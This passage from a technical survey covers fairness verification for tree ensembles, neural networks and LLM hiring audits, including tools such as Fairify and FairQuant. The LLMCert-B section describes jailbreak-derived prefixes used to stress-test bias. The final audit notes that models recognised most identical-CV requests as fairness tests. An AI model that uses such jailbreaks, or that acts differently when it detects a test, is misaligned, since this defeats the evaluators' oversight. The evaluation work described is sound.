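If the true count is zero, every subproblem also has a count of zero, so there is nothing to draw and XCount always returns zero. An estimate above zero therefore proves that sensitive regions exist, but an estimate of zero does not prove that there are none. The theorem as stated would limit the chance of a false zero to 10%, but its proof works only if the true count is at least about 1,640 at these settings. Sensitive regions come in pairs, so the smallest possible count above zero is two. We calculate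 that with a count of two, the final sample would be empty in at least 13.5% of runs.

XCount already counts each subproblem exactly before merging the counts, and the true total count is zero only if every subproblem count is zero. A tester who wants a proof should therefore use the subproblem counts instead of the merged estimate. If they are all zero with *G* = 0 and *d* large enough to compare every pair of protected values, the protected attribute never changes the ensemble's total, and the ensemble is causally fair.

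That conclusion applies to the ensemble as XCount encodes it. In the experiments, the tool kept three decimal places of each tree's output. If it rounds to the nearest thousandth, the difference between two totals from 100 trees could be off by as much as 0.1. An error of that size is small compared with a gap of 2, but it is twice the gap of 0.05 used for two of the ten data sets.

### Results on 3,194 instances

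Naik and colleagues trained ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, with depths from 3 to 6, on ten data sets. For each model they treated up to eight features in turn as the protected one, which gave 3,194 instances, each limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Most of the data sets are not about people (they include wine quality, particle physics and images of clothing), so the results measure speed and provide little evidence about discrimination. Two of the three competing tools, Ganak and ApproxMC, are general programs for counting the solutions of a logical formula.

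| Method | Type of count | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | approximate | 1,552 (49%) |
| Ganak | exact | 721 (23%) |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 579 (18%) |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | exact | 153 (5%) |

Size was the main obstacle. XCount finished fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 thresholds. On the instances that Ganak also finished, 99% of XCount's counts were within 10% of the exact count, much better than the guaranteed 90%. Soos and colleagues also found Pepin more accurate than required, with an average error of about 10% when they had allowed 80%.

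Most of XCount's advantage comes from splitting the problem rather than from sampling. On 509 instances from census data, a single large diagram solved 68, a version of XCount that merged the subproblems exactly solved 289, and the full tool solved 345. A tester who wants an exact count therefore gives up only about a sixth of the instances the full tool can solve.

Region counts are probably most useful for comparing versions of one model. Naik and colleagues retrained census models with increasing L1 regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated trees. The number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy barely changed. They divided the inputs into the same regions for every version, using the thresholds from all of them. Otherwise, a model could appear to improve merely because it had fewer thresholds, and so fewer regions to count.

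## Proving fairness or finding violations in neural networks

To prove a neural network causally fair, a tool has to analyze weighted sums over whole ranges of inputs, because neural networks don't divide their inputs into boxes as tree ensembles do. Most tools do this by comparing two copies of the same network.

### Two copies of one network

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a hiring network that is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are an interview mark from 1 to 5, sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and 0 to 5 years of experience. It has two hidden neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with 0:

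- *h*₁ = max(0, 2 × interview + 0.5 × sex + 1.2 × experience)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −0.2 × interview + 0.7 × sex + 0.4 × experience)

The output is 0.2 × *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the network accepts an applicant if the output is above 0.

To look for discrimination by sex, we write these formulas down twice, once for a person *x* and once for a person *x*′, and give them to a solver with four constraints:

1. Every feature of *x* and *x*′ lies in its allowed range.
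2. *x* and *x*′ have the same interview mark and the same experience.
3. *x* and *x*′ differ in sex.
4. One output is below 0 and the other is above 0.

The answer "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample, "unsatisfiable" proves that no such pair exists, and a timeout decides nothing.

The hiring network is unfair. For an interview mark of 1 and three years of experience, it outputs 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man. There are only 30 combinations of mark and experience, so we can also test them all. Sex changes the decision in six of them, which gives a causal discrimination score of 0.2.

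The solver would find only five of those six. With a mark of 1 and no experience, a woman's output is 0.4 and a man's is exactly 0. The network rejects him because his output is not above 0, but the solver misses this case because constraint 4 requires an output below 0. If this were the network's only violation, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" even though the system is unfair. Biswas and Rajan write the constraint in this form, so a tester who uses it should check what the deployed system does with an output of exactly 0.

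Ordinary neural network verifiers check whether small changes to one given input can change the network's answer, but fairness concerns all inputs. Kim and colleagues point out that applying such a verifier to the whole input set would mean trying to prove that everyone gets the same decision. Fairness is one of the properties that compare several runs of a network, which are usually called *relational*. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) studies another, global robustness, which limits how much small input changes can change the output anywhere in the input space.

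### How Fairify makes the problem smaller

Biswas and Rajan first gave the two-copy constraints directly to an SMT solver, with a limit of 30 hours per network. The solver settled one of their 25 networks. Every hidden neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off (it outputs 0), so each one can double the number of cases. This growth also limits PyFair. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, reduces the number of cases in three steps.

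The first step divides the input set into regions by splitting features that have wide ranges. This gave 510 regions for the bank marketing data, 201 for the credit data and 16,000 for the census data. A counterexample in one region proves the whole network unfair, but proving it fair requires the solver to return "unsatisfiable" for every region. The protected attribute must not be split, because the solver never compares people from different regions. The procedure as printed makes no exception for protected attributes, so a tester whose protected attribute is age should check that the tool hasn't split it into ten-year ranges.

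In the second step, Fairify removes neurons that are off throughout a region. For example, one region for the hiring network contains applicants with an interview mark of 4 or 5 and experience of 0. The sum inside *h*₂ is at most −0.2 × 4 + 0.7 = −0.1 there, so *h*₂ is always off and can be removed. The remaining sum, 0.4 × interview + 0.1 × sex, is positive for everyone in the region, so the network is fair there. Fairify computes such limits layer by layer and uses the solver to check individual neurons where the limits are too loose. Removing neurons that are always off changes no answer in the region, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original.

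Fairify takes the third step only when the solver runs out of time on a region. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, notes which neurons never switch on, and removes those whose values are small compared with the rest. This is only a rule of thumb, because a neuron that stays off for all 1,000 inputs may still switch on for one input in a million, possibly the one where the network discriminates. A proof obtained after this step therefore covers only the reduced network. Counterexamples are less of a problem, because the tester can check them by running the pair on the original network.

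Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead, and they measured no loss of accuracy. This makes the proof valid again, but each region has its own reduced network, so a lender would have to keep all of them and send each applicant to the right one.

Fairify found counterexamples for 19 networks, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. According to the table of results, it attempted 3,020 regions, resorted to the rule of thumb in 182 and settled 48 of those.

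The undecided results were not evidence of fairness. In one census network with 221 neurons, Fairify processed only eight of the 16,000 regions and reached no verdict on any of them. When Biswas and Rajan doubled the time limits and made the regions smaller, it processed 24 regions of the same network and found counterexamples in 15. The longer run also found counterexamples in two more of the six undecided networks.

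Fairify can also check a stricter property, which allows the two people being compared to differ slightly in an unprotected feature as well, such as by five years of age. Proving this property also proves ordinary causal fairness, but a violation may not indicate discrimination on the protected feature. For example, a lender that ignores sex and refuses everyone under 25 would violate the property because it refuses a 24-year-old man and approves a 25-year-old woman.

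### What a partial proof is worth

The credit network GC4 has 24 neurons. With sex as the protected attribute, Fairify found counterexamples in 2 of the network's 201 regions and proved the other 199 fair, taking about a second per region.

If the regions are equally large, all the discrimination lies in 2/201 of the input set, so the causal score is at most about 1.0%. Like BoxQTE's bounds for tree ensembles, this limit has no probability of error. However, one of the 201 verdicts depended on the rule of thumb. If that verdict was one of the proofs, the limit for the original network is 3/201, or about 1.5%.

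Unlike a sampled bound of 1%, the partial proof also shows where the problem is. A lender could have staff decide all applications from the two bad regions and rely on the proofs for the rest. Whether this is practical depends on how many applicants fall in those regions, since 1% of the combinations in a schema could describe 30% of a lender's customers.

Fairify's results are much less informative for the credit network GC3, where it found counterexamples in 195 regions and proved only 6 fair. It stops at the first counterexample in a region, so each of the 195 might contain only one discriminatory pair or consist entirely of discriminatory inputs. When Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on the same network with age as the protected attribute, it found 194 counterexamples among more than 435 trillion possible inputs. These results are compatible with any causal score from almost 0 to 97%.

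### FairQuant's three shares

FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, narrows this range. It reports the share of inputs it has proved fair, the share it has proved unfair and the share it could not decide:

1. Take a region, at first the whole input set. Compute limits on the output for all the women in it, and separately for all the men.
2. If both ranges lie above 0, or both lie below 0, the region is fair. If one lies above 0 and the other below, every pair in the region is a counterexample, so the region is unfair.
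3. Otherwise, split the region in two along the unprotected feature that seems to influence the output most, and repeat.

For the hiring network, the first output ranges are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both include 0, so FairQuant splits the inputs by interview mark. For marks of 4 and 5, the outputs are at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, so the network accepts everyone with those marks. This proves 12 of the 30 pairs (40%) fair. A further split proves the pairs with a mark of 3 fair, which adds 20%. Six of the remaining 12 pairs are the violations, and more splits would separate them from the other six.

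The computed ranges can be wider than the real ones. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the computed lower limit is −1.8, although we calculate that the output never falls below −0.6. The output could reach −1.8 only if two hidden neurons both had a value of 14 at the same time, which no input can cause. Wider ranges leave more regions undecided but never lead to a false proof.

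FairQuant stops splitting a region and leaves it undecided after 20 halvings, when the region holds about a millionth of the input set. From the fifteenth halving on, it also tests up to ten random pairs in each undecided region. If one of them is a counterexample, FairQuant stops splitting that region and leaves all of it undecided.

As with BoxQTE, the results show that the causal score is at least the share proved unfair and at most that share plus the undecided share.

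Kim and colleagues tested the 25 networks from Fairify's benchmark and seven that they trained on the COMPAS data, four of which are larger than any in the benchmark. The protected attributes were age for the bank and credit networks, gender for the census networks and race for the COMPAS networks. Here is a selection of the results:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Fair | Unfair | Undecided | FairQuant's time | Proved fair by Fairify |
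|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GC4 | 10 | 99.65% | 0% | 0.34% | 0.29 s | 99% in 4 min |
| Credit, GC3 | 9 | 58.44% | 0% | 41.55% | 6.8 s | 3% in 8 min |
| Bank, BM4 | 300 | 87.03% | 0% | 12.96% | 71 s | 4% in 35 min |
| Census, AC5 | 128 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% | 4 min | 0% in 33 min |
| Census, AC4 | 200 | 24.79% | 0% | 75.20% | 8 min | 0% in 36 min |
| COMPAS, smallest | 24 | 97.27% | 2.72% | 0% | 0.01 s | 80% in 17 min |
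| COMPAS, largest | 10,000 | 97.59% | 2.40% | 0% | 101 s | out of memory |

FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so no verifier could have proved any of the 25 benchmark networks fair for the attributes tested, however much time it had.

FairQuant proved no measurable share of inputs unfair in any of the 25 benchmark networks, partly because it stops splitting a region once it finds a counterexample there. The zeros in the "unfair" column therefore don't show that the networks are fair. The causal score of AC5, for example, could be anything from just above 0 to 81%. Kim and colleagues expect deeper splitting to narrow such ranges but take more time.

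FairQuant decided every input of a COMPAS network with 10,000 hidden neurons, but the input set may be small enough to test exhaustively. The "unfair" shares of all seven COMPAS networks are multiples of 0.16%, or 1/625, which suggests that the input set has only 625 equivalence classes, of which between 11 and 17 are discriminatory. If so, a tester with no access to the weights could get the same exact score by running 1,250 inputs.

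The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. When there are too many inputs to run them all, verifiers have been tested on networks with up to about 300 hidden neurons, and they often leave a large share of cases undecided. Sampling has no such limit, and VeriFair used it to check a group fairness property of a system with 16 million parameters.

### Training and repairing networks

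Because it is hard to prove that a trained network is fair, some researchers try to build fairness into the training. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a fair network and try to keep it fair while it learns.

The starting networks have tiny random weights. Fairify proved all six fair over the full input set, in 2 to 38 minutes each. This is much easier than proving a trained network fair, because the starting networks have learned almost nothing. The one for census data was 75.4% accurate, about what it would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

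During training, a procedure called randomised response replaces some of the protected values with random ones. With *m* possible values, each record keeps its true value with probability

*p* = e^*γ* ÷ (e^*γ* + *m* − 1).

With two sexes and *γ* = 0, *p* is 0.5, so the recorded sex is noise and the network can learn nothing useful from it. Zhang and Sun choose *γ* so that the expected effects of training on different protected values cancel out.

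Accuracy fell from 80.84% to 80.17% on average over nine combinations of data set and protected attribute. Most of the loss came from COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. On the law school data, an ordinary network changed its prediction for 74% of the test records when gender changed. The new method reduced this to zero, and accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points. Training on the census data took 2% longer than usual. The method also ran on a network with about 8.4 million parameters.

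Zhang and Sun describe the finished networks as provably fair, but the argument has two gaps. First, it requires the starting network to give numerically equal outputs for different protected values, whereas Fairify proves only that the decisions agree. Second, the main theorem covers only the expected result of a training step. Suppose each step moves the weight on sex up or down by 0.001 with equal probability. The expected change is zero, but after 10,000 steps the weight will typically have drifted by about 0.1.

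The evidence for the finished networks is therefore the test on held-out records, where changing the protected attribute never changed a prediction. For the census data, finding no changed predictions in 6,512 records gives a 99% upper confidence bound of 0.07% on the rate of such changes, if the records are a random sample of the relevant population. For the credit data, with 200 test records, the bound is 2.3%. A developer who needs a proof could run a verifier on the finished network or leave the protected attribute out of the inputs.

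Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, guarantee a weaker property, but more firmly. Their network contains a large part that makes accurate predictions and two small parts that set lower and upper limits on its output. The network replaces any value outside these limits with the nearest limit. A solver can then ignore the large part and search for violations using only the limits and the simple output layer. Training continues until the solver proves that no violation is left, which doesn't always happen. When it does, the proof covers the complete network and every input.

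The property to be proved is that changing the protected features moves the output by no more than a chosen amount. If that amount is 0.1 and the approval cutoff is 0, the network can give a man 0.05 and an otherwise identical woman −0.03, approving only him. So even when the property holds, the causal discrimination score can be above zero unless the chosen amount is zero.

Ma and colleagues instead repair networks that are already trained. Their tool, ProF, adjusts the weights until a solver can guarantee equal decisions within the equivalence class of each chosen applicant. The guarantee covers only those classes, but ProF also improved fairness across the input space by an average of 93.16%, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier method. If a network discriminated on 10% of inputs, a 93.16% improvement would leave about 0.7%. If the chosen classes have few members, a tester can confirm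 their fairness just by running every member through the network.

### Ranking violations by the number of outcomes

A search can return thousands of counterexamples, so a developer has to decide which to examine first. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, rank them by how many different outcomes the members of one equivalence class receive. They divide the network's output, a score from 0 to 1, into intervals of 0.05 and count how many intervals the class occupies. If four applicants who differ only in race get scores of 0.12, 0.14, 0.38 and 0.71, they receive three different outcomes, because the first two scores fall in the same interval.

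Their tool, HyFair, also compares two copies of the network, but it uses a different kind of solver to find the pair whose outputs differ most. It then searches randomly around that pair for classes with more outcomes. In one census network, an average run found 2,245 discriminatory classes, each with up to 19 different outcomes. Only about four reached 19, so a developer could look at those first.

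This ranking measures the spread of scores rather than changes in decisions. If the cutoff for approval is 0.5, scores of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95 are three outcomes but all mean approval. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same but lead to different decisions. The ranking is therefore most useful when the score itself matters, for example because it sets an interest rate.

The rankings also showed that a repair can make discrimination worse. After Akash and colleagues retrained another census network on the discriminatory inputs they had found, the share of searched classes that were discriminatory rose from 57% to 81%, and the largest number of outcomes rose from about 17 to 20.

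HyFair usually found counterexamples faster than Fairify, and it found more of them in 17 of 20 networks. But Akash and colleagues write that they certified two bank networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair because HyFair found no counterexamples, although their table lists counterexamples that Fairify found in both. In BM7, the largest number of outcomes that Fairify found in one class averaged 5.2 over repeated runs, so the 0.05 threshold cannot explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the solver reached its 100-second limit, in which case the correct verdict was "undecided".

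### What a proof assumes

If a solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every region without using heuristics, the proof covers a mathematical description of the network. A tester still has to check that the description matches the system in use.

A proof of fairness holds only for the input ranges it covers. Biswas and Rajan take each feature's range from the training data, so the census proofs would cover working weeks of 1 to 100 hours. If the oldest person in a lender's training data is 75, a proof with those ranges does not apply to an applicant of 80. The lender can widen the ranges and repeat the proof, or have the software reject any value outside them. The values used for the protected attribute also limit what a proof covers. Kim and colleagues reduced age to two values and race to white and non-white, and a proof using those categories would not rule out different treatment of two non-white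 groups.

SMT solvers typically treat a network's sums as exact, while computers round them. This rounding can change a decision in the hiring network. For the man with an interview mark of 1 and no experience, the exact output is 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the network rejects him. In double precision, the usual number format in Python, −0.2 + 0.7 gives 0.49999999999999994. This raises his output slightly above 0, so the network accepts him. In single precision, which is common for neural networks, the output is 0 again. The causal score is therefore 6/30 in one format and 5/30 in the other.

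Rounding can only change decisions that are very close to the cutoff. When features have limited sets of values, a tester can use the solver to find every class whose output is within a small margin of the cutoff, such as 0.0001, and run those classes on the deployed system. The margin has to be larger than the largest possible rounding error. If there are too many classes to run, the proof still assumes exact arithmetic. A lender that later compresses the network to a less precise number format needs to repeat the check.

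The verifier can also make rounding errors. Tools that compute output ranges in ordinary computer arithmetic should round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Otherwise, a range that includes 0 may appear to lie just above it.

A proof about the network alone misses discrimination in how the system converts the network's inputs, as with the bank that hid gender in the last digit of the salary. It also misses discrimination in how the lender uses the output, for example if the cutoffs differ for men and women. To rule out both kinds, the tester can include the conversion and the cutoff in the solver's constraints, or read the code to confirm that neither depends on the protected attribute.

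Testing the complete system with random pairs of application forms is also worthwhile. It doesn't replace the proof, but a single counterexample would show that the description given to the solver is wrong. Biswas and Rajan had to rewrite their networks as Python functions for the solver, and a tester can check such a translation by running the same inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs.

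## Testing language models, whose inputs cannot be listed

Some employers now use a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to decide from CVs whom to interview. The input is free text, so there is no input schema to enumerate. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that there are roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

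Proving a language model fair from its weights is not yet a realistic alternative to testing. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) tries to formally certify the fairness of text classifiers with up to 10 transformer blocks, the repeated layers of a language model. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, existing verifiers lose so much precision on larger models that their results are inconclusive. Verifiers also need access to the model's weights, which many vendors keep secret.

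The protected attribute is harder to isolate too. A CV rarely states the applicant's race, so testers usually change the name. They borrow this method from labour economists, who sent employers identical CVs under White-sounding and Black-sounding names. But a name can also suggest social class, and the rest of the text contains other clues to race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racially biased decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of anonymised CVs still reveals demographic identity. A name test leaves those clues unchanged, so its score measures the effect of the names tested, which is not the same as the effect of race.

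### Two identical applications, two different answers

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies causal fairness to language models. Causal fairness assumes that a system gives the same answer to the same input, but language models often don't. They compute a probability for each possible next token and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities.

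Suppose a model approves every applicant independently with probability 0.9, whatever the name. Two identical applications get different answers if the model approves the first and refuses the second, or the reverse:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

A tester who runs each CV once under a man's name and once under a woman's will therefore report a causal discrimination score of about 18%, although there is no discrimination. Adding names raises the score further. With four names, all four answers agree only 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so the naive score is 34%. With eight names it is 57%.

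A single counterexample also stops being a proof, because the two answers may differ by luck.

Many testers try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the randomness, but not all. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches with those of other users, and that batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change the answer. Some serving software has a deterministic mode, but the one described in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) is off by default.

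*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters for those between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, repeated answers should therefore differ mainly for borderline applicants, who are also the ones for whom a slight bias would change the decision.

The definition of fairness needs a small change for such systems. A natural version requires every member of an equivalence class to have the same *probability* of approval. No finite number of runs can establish this, even for one CV, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8999 produce almost identical records.

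### Separating the effect of the name from chance

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the model approves the same CV under two different names. A tester can compare them in several ways.

**Identical pairs.** The tester also submits the same CV twice under the same name and counts how often the answers differ. If pairs with different names disagree no more often than identical pairs, the test has found nothing. The baseline turns out to be a blunt instrument, though. Averaging the identical pairs for both names, the excess is

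*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)]/2 = (*p* − *q*)².

A difference of 10 percentage points in the chance of approval thus adds only one point to the rate of disagreement.

The tester can run each version of a CV many times and compare the approval rates directly. If the probabilities of approval are 0.9 and 0.8, about 200 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Detecting it by checking whether the two versions get different decisions more often than identical pairs do would take about 30,000 pairs of each kind. Repeated runs support the claim that the chances of approval differ by less than a stated margin. When both probabilities are 0.9, reducing that margin to one percentage point takes about 6,900 runs of each version for a single CV.

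Running many CVs once per name and comparing the overall approval rates takes much less computation, but it estimates a group score, in which bias for a name on some CVs can cancel out bias against it on others. This cannot happen with the excess over identical pairs, because it is a square and so is never negative.

With fixed randomness, the tester uses the same random numbers for both versions of an application. In the simplest case, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves the applicant if the number is below the approval probability. Identical applications then always get the same answer. Applications with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 get different answers only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens 10% of the time.

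| Approval probabilities | Different names disagree | Identical pairs disagree (average) | Excess | Different names disagree, same random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 26% | 25% | 1 point | 10% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16 points | 40% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 points | 100% |

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) shows how to do this for whole texts. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The second run reuses the first run's random numbers. For a one-word yes or no answer, this method gives the figures in the last column. *Position* (2026) recommends controlled sampling or fixed seeds for all paired fairness tests.

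If the randomness is fixed and the server adds no variation of its own, one disagreement again proves that the name affected the model's calculations. However, the tester must control the sampler, which usually requires having the model's weights. The result also describes the model when both applicants share the same random numbers, whereas in an employer's use each applicant would get new ones.

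How much the correction matters depends on the model. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models judge transcripts of customer service calls, then changed details such as the agent's name or past performance scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its verdict in 10.57% of the altered pairs and never when given the same transcript again. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%. Without the correction, the two models look about equally unfair, but most of DeepSeek-R1's changes would have happened even if the transcripts had stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 may still be unfair, because if the repeats are a fair baseline for both versions of each transcript, an excess of 1.88 points means the probability of a given verdict typically differs between versions by √0.0188, or about 14 percentage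 points.

### When any rewording changes the answer

Even with all the randomness gone, changing a name also changes the wording of the input, and almost any change of wording can change a language model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, the answer changed in 14.1%.

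Researchers have proposed using paraphrases that alter about as many tokens as the swap as the baseline, since larger edits change more answers. They then repeated an earlier study of medical advice that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers significantly more than rerunning the same prompt did. Only two of those 14 remained significant when compared with the paraphrases, and no gender edit did.

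This baseline changes the claim more than the others do. It tests whether gender matters more than an arbitrary rewording, while the causal score counts every decision that gender changes. If a model that always gives the same answer to the same input refuses a woman it would approve as a man, that decision still counts as discrimination, even if a misplaced comma might also have led to a refusal. The paraphrase test seems most useful for deciding whether a model is especially sensitive to gender or is erratic in general. A developer would fix the two faults differently, but either one rules out a causal score of zero.

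The direction of the changes helps to distinguish bias from erratic answers, because erratic answers should not consistently favour one group. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 biographies as those of professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing it to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 38%. Most biographies were so far from the borderline that this shift didn't change the answer. Measuring the shift requires the model's token probabilities, which some vendors don't provide.

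### Certificates for a stated distribution of prompts

If a tester can't list the prompts, they can still write down a procedure that generates them at random, and bound how often the model's answers to such prompts are biased. Chaudhary and colleagues do this with a tool called LLMCert-B:

1. Start from a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete a sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.
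2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. Run the model once on each prompt.
4. Have a bias detector, which is another program, classify the set of answers as biased or unbiased.
5. Repeat with 50 independent prefixes, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased set.

The prefixes are of three kinds. The first is a string of random tokens. The second is a mix of instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, with a few tokens replaced at random. The third is a jailbreak with noise added to its internal numerical representation, and it works only on models with public weights.

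The interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for small samples. Its lower end is the smallest probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the largest probability at which a result at least as bad would have that chance. If all 50 sets are unbiased, the lower end solves *p*⁵⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.929. This is the zero-hit bound again, with half of the 5% risk reserved for the upper end. A perfect run therefore certifies only that at most 7.1% of sets are biased. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take a perfect run of about 3,700 prefixes.

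The table gives the average bounds over 250 sentences about professions.

| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the row for Mistral 7B shows why a certificate covers only its own distribution. The model and the sentences are the same in both columns, yet the certificate is at least 92% for one kind of prefix and at most 42% for another. As with a change of population, a certificate gives no guarantee for prompts that the procedure rarely or never generates. An employer would need a certificate for a distribution of CVs and job adverts like its own.

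The certificate also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, so strictly its bounds apply to the detector's verdicts. It does not separate bias from chance either. If the detector counted any difference between two yes-or-no answers as bias, the model that approves everyone with probability 0.9 would be rated about 82% unbiased.

Later work improves parts of this method. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions, including the one above, as short programs that draw independent prompts, so a second team can rerun or modify exactly the same specification. For each sampled prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a bad answer instead of sampling an answer, so only the choice of prompts remains random. The applications so far concern matters such as privacy, but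 removing the randomness in the answers would also be valuable in a hiring test.

The guarantee still holds only for the stated distribution. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), for example, certifies models that grade other models' answers. It does this by adding noise to the graders' scores, and it states that the certificate covers only a fixed batch of comparisons and one way of altering them.

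### Two audits of recent models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models as hiring managers. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered yes or no to all 24,024 pairs at temperature zero.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models released since then either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap. These are group scores, but the counts of pairs with different answers also give a naive causal score:

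| Model | Gap (White minus Black) | Pairs with different answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | 1,396 | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | 547 | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 points | 3,643 | 15.2% |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, 953 of the 1,396 pairs favoured the White candidate and 443 the Black one. Dividing the difference between those two numbers by 24,024 gives the gap, and dividing their sum by 24,024 gives the causal score.

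GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had a gap of only −0.14 points, which is not significant. Gemma had the lowest count among the newer models, 547, so GPT-5.4-mini still gave different answers to at least that many pairs, or 2.3%. Its gap was small because the differences in the two directions almost cancelled out.

Gao and colleagues treat temperature zero as deterministic and report no results for pairs of identical prompts, so some of these differences may come from the servers. Such noise cannot push the causal score, the rate of disagreement between two names, below the average difference in their approval probabilities, so 2.3% is still a usable upper bound on that difference for Gemma, apart from sampling error. If a model had given the same answer to both prompts in every pair, the zero-hit bound at 99% confidence would be 0.02% for 24,024 independent pairs. Pairs for the same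 posting are not independent, so counting only the 6,006 postings gives a safer bound of 0.08%.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests concerned job applications, loans and emergency patients, and the models rated each case, decided on it, or ranked cases in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the gap in approvals was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

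This null result therefore supports an upper bound of about half a point on the average gap, for these five models together and these names. It is much weaker evidence about individual applicants, because the hiring test used only 12 base CVs, each with 40 different names. Even if the 12 were a random sample of all CVs and the name had made no difference for any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of CVs for which the name matters would be 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%.

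Vohra and Ravikiran tested the audit's sensitivity by planting artificial disparities in the rankings of patients and trying to recover them. They reliably found disparities of 0.25 and 0.5, but not 0.05 or 0.1. For rankings of job applicants, extra data let them rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names. For loans and patients, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively.

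They also caught a mistake in a side test with reworded instructions, where Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker CVs, and when they compared the same CVs, the difference shrank to 0.01. A causal test avoids this mistake only if the software actually sends every CV under every name.

When the models ranked four copies of one CV under different names, they gave all four the same rank every time. In a separate session, the models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the requests in which the CVs also differed in quality. Identical CVs and an obvious test always occurred together, so the audit can't show which caused the ties. Either way, a tester who shows a model all the members of an equivalence class side by side may learn very little about how it treats them one at a time, a problem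 that doesn't arise with a decision tree.
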